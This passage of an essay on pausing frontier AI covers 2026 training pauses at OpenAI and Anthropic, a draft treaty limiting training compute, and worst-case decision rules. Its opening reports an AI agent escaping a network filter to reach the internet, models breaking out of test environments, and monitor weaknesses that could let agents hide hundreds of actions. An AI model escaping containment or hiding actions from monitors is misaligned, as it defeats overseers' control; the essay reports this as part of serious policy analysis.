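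The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an AI agent in training got past a weak network filter and reached a public chatbot on the internet. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes. The company stopped training and evaluating its newest models, and stopped using them internally for work that involved software tools. ChatGPT and the paid services ran as usual, according to a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

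OpenAI rebuilt its model training environments during the pause. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which it published in October, describes how the company cut these environments off from the internet and had its strongest models try to break out of them. The models found several previously unknown flaws, including ways to escape from one machine to another and to reach the internet. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI abandoned the run in which the agent had escaped and planned a new one with more training against such behaviour.

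OpenAI did not return to its old way of working, which fits AI Impacts' point that restrictions seldom disappear completely. Its models now train offline, and in August it estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work. It is less certain how well the new safeguards work. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had repaired the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

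### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, froze some of its reinforcement learning environments in the summer, after its own models had broken out of test environments. On 30 November it announced a longer delay. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns general patterns from huge amounts of data. He said that no incident had caused the delay and that the company wanted better security and alignment first, in a passage reproduced by StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. (Alignment means getting a system to act as its makers intend.)

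Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff from improving its models to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others. The company also repaired over 18,000 security flaws and introduced a 14-day wait before it uses any new frontier model to help build more capable ones.

By 3 December pretraining was still on hold. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay did not affect the models Anthropic was already selling. The company was prepared to extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller research projects continued and that Amodei expected them to make up for some of the lost time, but by no means all of it.

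Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated how far the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. The AI Futures Project's modelling gave a median of only two to three days if the rest of the research continued, although he thought this was slightly too low. Keeping the 14-day wait in force while AI took over more and more of the research would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in an industry whose leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both men could be right, because a delay that removes much of a company's lead may barely change when the technology becomes dangerous.

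### Whether progress caught up afterwards

No obvious jump in capability followed either of OpenAI's pauses. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about seven weeks after training resumed. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), a Brazilian article based on interviews by the news site Axios, reports that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic considered their unreleased models better than any released system at mathematics, science and AI research, and harder to control. Ordinary progress would also produce better models, so this is not clear evidence of catching up after a pause.

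A jump would have been hard to see in any case. With usable computing power growing sixfold a year, a pause of 11 days builds up a backlog of about 6%, two weeks about 7%, and Anthropic's six weeks about 23%. METR also found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), and a speed-up that large would hide a few per cent of catching up.

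Each of these pauses also involved only one company. While OpenAI waited, its rivals could go on training, so the industry's most advanced systems never stopped improving. A company that pauses alone may lose its lead, but the sudden leap described in the overhang argument can happen only if all the leading developers have stopped. Investors also stayed, whereas AI Impacts would expect them to leave under a real ban. Anthropic disclosed its delay in a stock market filing on 26 October and raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares three weeks later.

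Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic stopped. In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical software developer points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. He accepts that the schedule probably did change, since a false statement in the filing would be legally risky. But Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough, and it released two new models on 9 November, during the delay. A company could describe an ordinary scheduling problem as a safety pause, and its rivals could not check before deciding whether to pause as well.

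## Enforcing a halt to AI, or never lifting it

The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic were voluntary and short. A halt binding every developer for years would need inspectors, penalties and an agreement between rival governments. Critics fear that such a halt could lead to war, tyranny or the permanent loss of a technology that might have saved many lives.

By September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had all said they supported some kind of slowdown, but they disagreed on how to do it, according to WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*. President Trump replied that fears of AI going rogue were overblown and that only China was happy about them. Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, wanted to negotiate a freeze with China on training and releasing new models until both governments could be sure of keeping control.

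### What the draft agreement would forbid

A year earlier, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies the danger of AI escaping human control, had drafted such a deal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. The treaty would mainly limit the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model.

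| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run, which may use only listed methods |
| Over 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the limit is below what companies had already used. People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ operations.

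A limit on computing would soon become ineffective if research continued. Each year, better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third of what it was. After a little over four years at that rate, a training run of 10²² operations, which would need no approval, could produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ today. The draft therefore also bans research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Governments would have to stop people teaching or publishing the most dangerous of this research. Work on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, would remain legal.

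### How inspectors would check

Within 120 days, each country would have to register every group of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and move the chips to declared sites. Inspectors there could watch the chips through cameras, measure their power use and rerun some of the declared work. They could also require slow cables between chips, which would let companies run existing models but make it hard to train new ones. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owners would have to switch them off.

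Research is harder to check because it may need only a few people and ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues propose that officials interview researchers, keep track of where they work and offer asylum to whistleblowers. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, but about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of AI.

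The table shows how long a hidden group of chips would take to break the limit, given their assumptions about chip speed, and how hard they think the group would be to find.

| Hidden H100 chips | How hard to find | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Quite difficult | 4 months | 32 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours | 4 months |

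A government could therefore probably get away with one small violation. To go a hundred times over the limit, it would have to hide 1,000 chips for three years or hide many more chips, and inspectors and whistleblowers would be much more likely to notice either.

### Conflict over suspected cheating

Bostrom lists fourteen ways that a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Some are ordinary political failures. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people unwilling to pause again when it mattered, and a campaign might turn AI safety into a partisan issue. Others could end in catastrophe. For example, an international agreement could lead to conflict if countries accused each other of cheating.

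Under the draft agreement, an accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, can then demand extra monitoring, make the country give up its chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any coalition member with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence may sabotage it, seize the chips or bomb the site. The other members promise not to retaliate. These powers can also be used against countries that never joined or have left.

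The danger is that a government would attack over a false alarm. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a rival has a secret project, and that intelligence agencies would detect 90% of such projects but raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. Only about a third of their alarms would then be real.

The draft includes surprise inspections to settle such cases, with access within 24 hours and up to 20 visits a year to each country. But the council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto inspections of their own sites. By the same rule, either could block a finding that its own attack was unjustified. The inspections would therefore work worst in a dispute between these two countries, whose conflict would be the most dangerous.

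Scher and colleagues cite Iran and Iraq as precedents. Iran faced sanctions, a cyberattack on its uranium centrifuges and, in June 2025, Israeli and American air strikes. The United States and Britain bombed Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors. Neither country had nuclear weapons, so these cases are weak evidence of what would happen if the United States suspected China of breaking a halt. A better comparison is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The United States accused Russia of breaking it and withdrew in 2019, and the treaty collapsed without a war between the two countries.

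Governments might cheat on a halt even if they believed that superintelligence could kill everyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two rivals who each expect the other to launch if they wait. A catastrophe would hurt both, whoever caused it, so its size doesn't affect the choice between launching and waiting. Each rival therefore considers only the prize for being first, and both may launch even when they expect to end up worse off.

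This result depends on the rival launching anyway. If a launch has a 20% chance of killing everyone and the rival is certain to launch, a country that waits still faces a 20% risk. If inspections would stop the rival nine times out of ten, waiting cuts the risk to 2%, and the risk of catastrophe becomes a reason to hold back. Tan thinks verification would slow the race during development but add instability near the end, when one side might rush to finish first. He suggests that sharing the gains from AI would reduce the temptation to rush.

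The best reply to the fear that enforcing an agreement could cause war is that a race without one could too. Scher and colleagues warn that AI able to undermine nuclear deterrence would give governments a reason to strike first. An agreement might make war less likely if both sides trusted the inspections. In a September essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that any deal with China must have "ironclad verifiability" or be limited enough that cheating would not be a mortal military threat, according to WKAR. The draft agreement does not meet the first condition as long as each power can veto inspections of its own sites.

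### Surveillance that keeps growing

Chips get cheaper and training methods improve, so every year it takes less equipment to train a dangerous model. Inspectors who began with large data centres might have to move on to offices, universities and eventually home computers. A government that can search all these places could use that power against its opponents, and people might get used to living under such searches. Critics of a long ban argue that keeping it for more than a few decades would probably require a global police state. Bostrom also warns that enforcement could push the world towards totalitarianism.

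Controls on dangerous knowledge can last a long time. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment somebody produces it, even if that person has never worked for the government. The law is still in force 80 years later, but the United States has remained a democracy and the secrecy has affected few people directly. International inspectors also monitor more than 700 nuclear sites without governing the host countries. Long-lasting controls can therefore stay narrow, at least when the technology needs rare materials and large plants.

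Scher and colleagues want to ban research mainly because better methods might eventually let people train advanced AI on home computers. They think monitoring home computers would be wrong, so they want to stop the improvements that would make it seem necessary. Some research would probably continue despite the ban. Even if better methods made training only 1.3 times more efficient each year, instead of three times, unapproved runs would reach the level of ability banned today after about 18 years. Governments that wanted a longer halt would have to tighten the limits and search more places.

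Scher and colleagues also answer that superintelligence is the greater threat to freedom, because whoever controlled it, perhaps one to ten people, could hold power that nobody could challenge. This is a good reply to people who want companies to race ahead without oversight, but it is less persuasive against a slower approach that kept both AI companies and governments under public control.

### Less careful developers taking the lead

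If only careful developers stop, others will catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Bostrom adds that a halt with an exception for national security could move AI work into the military, where there would be less public oversight and more interest in destructive uses.

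Smaller AI companies have the opposite fear. A researcher at the Institute of Foundation Models, backed by the United Arab Emirates, told the reporters that his institute was about six months behind the leaders and that an industry-wide freeze would let whoever had the best model dominate the market. Cohere, a Canadian company, said that a slowdown arranged privately among the leading companies would lock in their advantage. WKAR reports that four customers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' alleged deal to slow down is illegal.

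A halt would preserve the leaders' position if everybody obeyed it, but they would lose their lead if nobody else did. Both fears could come true if governments enforced the halt at home but not abroad. American start-ups would then be stuck behind Anthropic and OpenAI while foreign companies overtook all of them. It might be catastrophic if a less careful developer reached superintelligence first, though a loss of competition would not be a catastrophe in itself.

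Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have had mixed results. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members, and Scher and colleagues note that people generally credit it with limiting the number of nuclear powers. But India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without joining, and North Korea left and built them despite sanctions. A ban on superintelligence would fail if even one country built it anyway.

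The best reason to think outsiders could be stopped is that few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their circuits. The coalition could refuse to sell these chips and machines to countries outside it. This advantage will shrink as China builds its own supply chain, and it would not help against a new kind of AI that needed little computing power.

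### A temporary halt that becomes permanent

A halt could become permanent without anybody intending it. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who resolves to get into cold water but balks when the moment comes. People who agreed to launch superintelligence in ten years might want another ten when the date arrived. Even if no individual changed their mind, each new group of people in charge might be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting.

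Governments would also struggle to agree that the danger had passed. Since a dangerous AI might pass its tests, a rule that required proof of safety could keep the halt in place for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it only after alignment researchers have a years-long record of success, experts agree that their methods work, and the world has strong controls on misuse and a jointly monitored project to build the system. Leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. If there were five conditions, each with an independent 80% chance of being met within 30 years, the chance that all five would be met by then would be about one in three.

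The draft's rules would also make the halt difficult to end. It would have no expiry date, and the United States and China would each have a veto over relaxing it. A country could withdraw with a year's notice, but first it would have to give up or disable its large groups of AI chips.

Some past moratoriums have become permanent. In 2011 Germany suspended its oldest reactors for three months, and by the end of the summer it had decided to close all its nuclear plants. The nuclear powers voluntarily stopped testing weapons in 1958 and resumed three years later, but in 1963 they agreed to ban all tests except underground ones, and that ban still applies. Bans on human cloning have also lasted, but the 1974 halt to DNA experiments lasted only about a year.

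Countries gave up little under the bans that lasted. Germany could burn coal instead of using nuclear power, the nuclear powers could still test weapons underground, and countries that ban human cloning lose little wealth or military strength. A country that gave up superintelligence might lose a great deal of both, so it would have a much stronger reason to end the ban. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, and he worries more about a single dominant power or an international body that could decide how long to wait.

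The fear that a halt would be permanent also conflicts with the fear that nobody could enforce it. If cheaper chips and better methods eventually let anyone train a powerful model, the halt will end even if governments want it to continue. Governments could make it permanent only by expanding surveillance as training became easier, so a permanent halt would probably come with a police state.

### Whether stopping too much is the smaller mistake

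Katja Grace, who co-founded AI Impacts, argued in November 2026 that stopping AI too much would risk far less than stopping it too little, and that a permanent stop is unlikely. The case for the first claim is strong, because people could recover from a halt that lasted ten years too long but not from extinction.

How much the chance of a permanent halt matters depends on how bad a permanent halt would be. Suppose that launching superintelligence now has a 20% chance of causing extinction, and that a halt which eventually ends would cut this to 5%. The second column shows the probability of the halt becoming permanent above which launching now would be the better choice.

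| What a permanent halt would be like | Chance of permanence that would make the halt a mistake |
|---|---|
| 80% as good as a future with safe superintelligence | Never a mistake |
| Half as good | Over 33% |
| No better than extinction | Over 16% |
| As bad as a safe future is good | Over 8% |

Grace's argument implies that even a substantial chance of a permanent halt is acceptable if life without superintelligence would still be fairly good. That premise is weaker if a permanent halt would mean worldwide tyranny, or would leave humanity exposed to other extinction risks until one of them happened. It is also weaker for anyone who cares mainly about people alive today and expects superintelligence to cure ageing, because on Bostrom's figures a permanent halt would deprive those people of nearly all of a 1,400-year life.

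Critics of a long ban lend some support to her second claim. They argue that countries would be tempted to break the ban because AI could make them enormously rich, and point out that governments have failed even to eliminate tax havens. If they are right, the ban is more likely to collapse than to last forever.

But a collapse could be dangerous too, because the first country to break the ban might be the least careful and could exploit any overhang. Suppose the halt has a 50% chance of ending in an orderly way, with a 5% risk of extinction at launch, a 40% chance of collapsing into a race with a 30% risk, and a 10% chance of being permanent. The chance of a safe launch is just over 75%, compared with 80% for launching now. If a permanent halt is half as good as a safe future, the two choices have almost equal expected value. In this example, how the halt ends matters more than whether it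 ends, so showing that a permanent halt is unlikely would not be enough to justify a halt.

### Slowing down or stopping first

Amodei rejected a halt in a second essay on 30 November. He called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Instead, he wants the US government to be able to block dangerous training and releases. He also proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to help build the next one.

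Lifland, replying for the AI Futures Project the next day, supported the waiting period but thought it far too short. By the group's estimates, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he expects an international deal to be necessary.

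He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while the United States and China negotiate a slowdown. The pause would buy time and show China that the United States is serious. The draft agreement is one of the deals he suggests. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing to China, and try to slow China down as well.

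This plan reduces the risk of a permanent halt because it specifies in advance what to do if negotiations fail. But if the United States can pause alone for only about six months before a Chinese company catches up, negotiators would have to work very fast. The 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet nuclear weapons took nine years of on-and-off talks.

A smaller deal might be possible in that time. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China could suspend their largest training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors confirming that their biggest AI centres were idle. These sites are the hardest to hide, so inspectors would not need to search universities or question thousands of researchers. A short suspension would also be easier to end, but it would leave much less time for safety research than Lifland thinks is necessary.

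## Whether worst-case reasoning can choose between two dangerous options

The comparisons between launching, delaying and halting AI all relied on guessed probabilities, which many supporters of precaution would rather avoid. They say that when nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is, people should avoid the option with the worst possible outcome. That is good advice when only one option could end in catastrophe, but it is harder to follow when both could, as with spraying the stratosphere or refusing to. Sunstein's paralysis argument shows that the strong precautionary principle fails in such cases, but some more careful kinds of worst-case reasoning can still favor one option.

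### The dismal theorem

The mathematical argument for letting the worst case decide is Weitzman's dismal theorem. Let *C* be consumption about two centuries from now, after subtracting climate damage, with today's consumption set at 1. In the usual formula, an extra unit of consumption is worth *C*^(−η), where η, like γ in Jones's model, sets how quickly extra consumption loses value. If η is 2 and consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much as it is now.

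The amount people should give up today to guarantee one more unit in the future is then

E[*M*] = β × E[*C*^(−η)],

where β is a discount for the delay and E means the average over all possible futures. The theorem follows in three steps.

1. Suppose that the growth of consumption, ln *C*, follows a bell curve, and that economists know how wide the curve is. The average is then finite, because the bell curve makes extreme losses vanishingly rare.
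2. In reality economists have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations. Allowing for error in the estimate means averaging over many bell curves, some of them very wide, and the result is a curve with fat tails.
3. In a fat tail, the probability of a disaster falls only as a power of its size on this scale, while the value of an extra unit of consumption rises exponentially. The rising value always wins in the end, so E[*M*] is infinite.

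More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number makes it thin enough.

Weitzman does not take literally the implication that people should give up any amount of consumption now for a little more in the worst future. He sets a minimum level of consumption, below which civilisation dies, and ties it to λ, the value of civilisation per person, measured in multiples of what a person consumes. E[*M*] is then finite but grows without limit as λ grows, which is the formal version of the theorem.

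But nobody knows λ. Weitzman gives the example of a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life, with η at 2. If λ is 1,000, people should be willing to give up 83% of their consumption to avoid that risk. The same formulas give 33% if λ is 100, roughly the value that studies of individual lives suggest, and 98% if λ is 10,000.

The economist William Nordhaus (2009) replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations do not meet. The philosopher Corey Dethier argues in *Methodologies of Uncertainty* that this dispute is mostly not about evidence. Weitzman and Nordhaus agree that the worst climate outcomes are very unlikely and that nobody can say how unlikely. Nordhaus took this as a reason to leave them out of the calculation, while Weitzman took it as a reason to include them. More climate data cannot directly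 settle which possibilities an economist should count.

An analyst should treat worst cases the same way for both options. Weitzman himself said he didn't know how the fat tail of climate change compares with the fat tails of proposed remedies such as nuclear power and geoengineering.

### Two infinite losses

Suppose a government must choose between two options, and that for any loss *x* of at least one unit,

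- under option A, the chance of losing more than *x* is 0.01 × *x*^(−0.9)
- under option B, the chance of losing more than *x* is 0.001 × *x*^(−0.7).

Option A has a 1% chance of losing more than one unit, against 0.1% for B, but B is more likely to cause a loss above 100,000 units because it has the fatter tail. Each tenfold increase in the size of the loss makes it about eight times less likely under A but only five times less likely under B.

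These tails are fatter than those in Weitzman's table of warming, but they are plausible. Under his fat-tailed curve for climate sensitivity, damage would have a tail exponent of 0.9 if it grew about tenfold with each doubling of warming.

The average loss is infinite under both options because losses between 10 and 100 units add more to the average than losses between 1 and 10, losses between 100 and 1,000 add more again, and so on without end. The difference between the two averages is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined, so comparing them does not show that the options are equally bad. Even if the probability of every loss under option A were halved, its average would still be infinite, so the comparison could not show the improvement.

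Capping losses at *K*, so that every larger loss counts as *K*, makes both expected losses finite. Counted from one unit up to the cap, the expected loss is (*K*^0.1 − 1) ÷ 10 for A and (*K*^0.3 − 1) ÷ 300 for B.

| Cap (units) | Expected loss under A | Expected loss under B | Worse option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.02 | A |
| 1 million | 0.30 | 0.21 | A |
| 8.1 million | 0.39 | 0.39 | Equal |
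| 1 billion | 0.69 | 1.67 | B |
| 1 trillion | 1.48 | 13.3 | B |

The advice reverses when the cap is about 8 million units, although the options themselves haven't changed. If a unit is a thousand deaths, that is 8.1 billion deaths, close to the number of people now alive. Someone who counts only those people would find the two options about equally bad. Someone who also counts future generations would set the cap much higher and choose A. Leaving out losses beyond the cap, instead of counting them as equal to it, moves the reversal to about 33 million units.

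Some choices can be made without an average. If one option is less likely than the other to exceed any given loss, however small or large, it is better wherever the cap is set. A precaution that only made one tail thinner would pass this test. Neither A nor B passes, because their curves cross. The same is probably true of most of the hard choices about geoengineering and AI, where a measure reduces one danger and adds to another.

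### Setting a limit on how bad an outcome can be

Many philosophers and economists would avoid the infinities by assuming bounded utility, which limits how bad an outcome can be. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, places human extinction at that limit. He thinks treating it as infinitely bad is implausible, since people accept some risk of their own death in return for other things. With a bound, every average is finite and an analyst can compare any two options. Ikefuji and co-authors worked out which utility functions keep a cost-benefit analysis from depending too heavily on the shape of the tail. These exclude the standard kind, which Weitzman used.

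The bound works much like the cap in the example, except that it reflects a judgement about value. Suppose one policy has a 1% chance of killing a billion people and another has a 0.05% chance of causing extinction. The first policy's expected toll is 10 million deaths. If extinction is only as bad as the deaths of the roughly 8 billion people now alive, the second policy's expected toll is about 4 million, so it is the better choice. If extinction is worse than 20 billion deaths, because it also prevents future people from ever living, the second policy is worse. Phillips-Robins accepts that the result depends heavily on where the bound is set, and he wants officials to treat the numbers as suggestive and support them with an argument in words.

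When both options risk extinction and nothing else of comparable size, the bound hardly matters, because the better option is the one with the lower total chance of extinction. This was the case in choosing a launch date for superintelligence. But that comparison requires estimating probabilities, which worst-case reasoning was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Maximin, and Gardiner's conditions for using it

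Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, uses no probabilities. If launching superintelligence and waiting could both end in extinction, their worst outcomes are equally bad and maximin cannot choose between them. That holds even if the chance of extinction is one in two for one option and one in a million for the other. Phillips-Robins makes the same point about an official preparing for a pandemic. Every available policy leaves some chance of the worst pandemic, so maximin does not help the official choose.

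If the worst outcomes differ slightly, maximin does favor one option, but for a poor reason. Suppose a few thousand people would survive the worst engineered pandemic and nobody would survive the worst AI disaster. Following maximin would then mean accepting any chance of the pandemic, however high, to avoid any chance of the AI disaster, however low.

A related rule, minimax regret, also fails to settle the choice between launching superintelligence and waiting. *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak 2019) describes the rule as choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is the gap between the actual outcome and the best outcome any option would have brought. People who launched superintelligence and went extinct, when waiting would have saved them, would have lost the whole future. So would people who waited and died in a pandemic that superintelligence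 would have prevented. The largest regrets are therefore roughly equal as well.

The philosopher John Rawls, who made maximin famous in his theory of justice, thought it suitable only when nobody can give reliable probabilities, people care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious choice guarantees, and the other choices could end in ways that people can hardly accept. In 2006 Stephen Gardiner built a version of the precautionary principle on these conditions. Sunstein (2024) describes and criticises Gardiner's version in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*.

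Gardiner imagines a choice between an option that brings either $100 or being shot and one that brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. With no idea of the probabilities, most people would take the second, since another $50 is not worth the danger. He thinks climate policy is similar, because warming could be catastrophic, the climate is too complex for reliable probabilities, and the cost of stabilising emissions is manageable. Sunstein doubts that anyone could care so little about the cost, because maximin would require immediate, very deep cuts, which would raise energy prices and push people into poverty. Gardiner's argument is more convincing for moderate cuts than for the deepest ones.

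The example works only because the cautious option can end in nothing worse than a slap on the wrist. If it could also end in being shot, there would be no reason to give up the extra $50. A ban on solar geoengineering or a long halt to AI would likewise fail to guarantee an acceptable outcome if it could itself end in catastrophe. Gardiner's principle does not apply in such cases, which is at least better than forbidding every option. It still supports precautions whose worst outcome people could live with.

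Gardiner also restricts the principle to realistic threats. Phillips-Robins objects that any threshold of plausibility brings probabilities back, and that officials might as well use them throughout. This objection is only partly right, because judging that a threat has no credible mechanism takes much less information than estimating its probability. Gardiner's principle can therefore still require less information than a full cost-benefit analysis.

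### Sunstein's test, applied to AI

Sunstein's 2024 essay is about Knightian uncertainty, in which people can list the possible outcomes but cannot give them probabilities. He asks how much worse one option's worst case is than the other's, and what people would lose by avoiding it. Suppose one option's outcomes range from −5 to 10 and another's from −6 to 15. Under maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, people would choose the first. That is sensible if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, but not if it is trivial and 15 is much better than 10.

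In his view, maximin makes most sense when one worst case is much worse than the other, the possible gains are similar, and avoiding the worst case does not require giving up too much. The test does not require probabilities, but it does require a rough idea of how much better or worse each outcome is, not just a ranking.

The test gives reasons both for and against strict precautions on AI. Eliminating AI's worst cases would also eliminate what Sunstein calls extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Yet he concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when the chance of a real catastrophe is unknown and waiting for more information would be imprudent, and he includes AI among his examples. He accepts that people may end up taking too many precautions.

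That conclusion is fair for safety tests, security rules and other measures that mainly cost money, but it is less convincing for a worldwide halt that could lead to a war between nuclear powers or leave people exposed to an engineered pandemic. By Sunstein's test, the case for maximin weakens as the worst cases on the two sides get closer in severity.

He also points out that following maximin against every danger could ruin a society. If it faced hundreds of possible catastrophes and spent heavily to eliminate even one of them, it might have nothing left for very bad harms that were 90% likely to happen.

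Some economists deny that Knightian uncertainty exists. Milton Friedman argued that people's choices reveal probabilities even when they refuse to state any, and Phillips-Robins extends this to officials, who have to adopt some policy and so make an implicit bet. Sunstein replies that somebody could also infer probabilities from how his two Labradors choose to act around cars and strangers, but this does not mean the dogs know the odds. He is right that an implied probability may not reflect any knowledge of the odds. The simplest way to invent one is to treat every outcome as equally likely, but the result depends on how people list the outcomes. A list of "extinction" and "survival" gives extinction a chance of one half, while a list of "extinction", "tyranny" and "success" gives it one third.

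Sunstein nevertheless thinks total ignorance is rare and that officials can usually give a range. A range is sometimes enough to choose between the options. Suppose dangers unrelated to AI carry a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and ten years of research would lower the extinction risk from launching superintelligence by 2 to 20 percentage points. Waiting ten years adds at most about one percentage point of risk and removes at least two, so it is the better choice anywhere in those ranges. If the research might lower the risk by only half a point, the ranges overlap and no longer show which option is safer.

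### Steel's consistency requirement

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Steel tries to show how the precautionary principle can avoid paralysis. He says any usable version must specify how serious a harm must be, how good the evidence for it must be, and what people should then do. It must also be consistent, meaning that it may not recommend a precaution it would also forbid. If several precautions meet this requirement, people should prefer the least burdensome.

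One version of worst-case reasoning forbids any policy that has a scientifically plausible way of causing a global catastrophe. Gradual emissions cuts pass this test. They are expensive, but nobody has described a plausible way for them to kill hundreds of millions of people. A large spraying programme without emissions cuts fails, because a nuclear war could stop the spraying and cause rapid warming, known as termination shock. A halt to AI that allows countries to bomb one another's data centres probably fails too.

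A permanent ban on geoengineering is harder to classify. It would not cause severe warming, but it could leave people without protection from it. If failing to prevent a catastrophe counts as causing one, the ban fails along with the spraying programme. Otherwise the ban passes, but only because the rule is more lenient towards errors of omission than errors of commission. Zeckhauser and Wagner would reject that leniency, while people who think nobody may impose new dangers on others would accept it.

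When every option fails, people can require stronger evidence of danger than a plausible mechanism. Under a stricter standard, one option may pass while another still fails, so the choice depends on the evidence for each danger. People should set the standard before seeing the results, because otherwise they can choose one that gives the answer they want. Steel's requirement needs no numerical probabilities, but it only sorts options into acceptable and unacceptable, and may leave several in either group without ranking them.

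### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

Buchak keeps probabilities but gives bad outcomes more weight than an ordinary average does. She starts from the idea that reasonable people differ in how they weigh a chance of something very good against avoiding something bad. An ordinary average takes the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by the chance *p* of getting at least that much. In Buchak's version, a cautious person replaces *p* with a smaller number, such as *p*^2.5, so uncertain improvements count for less.

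Her climate example compares an industrious policy, which places no limits on emissions, with a precautionary one. Drastic warming is worth −10,000 to the future people who would live through it. Without drastic warming, the industrious policy is worth 500 to them and the precautionary policy 0. The last two rows of the table add a disaster that is caused by the precaution itself and is just as bad for them.

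| Policy | Chance of disaster | Value without disaster | Ordinary average | Average with *p*^2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrious | 5% | 500 | −25 | −764 |
| Precautionary | 1% | 0 | −100 | −248 |
| Precautionary, with a 1% danger of its own | 2% | 0 | −200 | −493 |
| Precautionary, with a 3% danger of its own | 4% | 0 | −400 | −970 |

The industrious policy has the higher ordinary average. Under Buchak's weighting, the precautionary policy ranks higher until the risk of catastrophe from the precaution itself reaches about 2.1%. Unlike maximin, this weighting can therefore justify a precaution with a small catastrophic risk and rule out one with a larger risk. In the last row, the precaution still lowers the total chance of disaster from 5% to 4%, but this reduction is too small to outweigh the loss of 500.

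She uses such cautious weights because today's governments are choosing for future people without knowing how much risk those people would accept. She compares these governments to a driver whose back seatbelts are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to set off anyway, but not to fix the belts first and arrive late. The weights must still be ones that a reasonable person could hold. She suggests that caring five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half is close to the limit. The weighting *p*^2.5 comes near that limit, and maximin is far beyond it.

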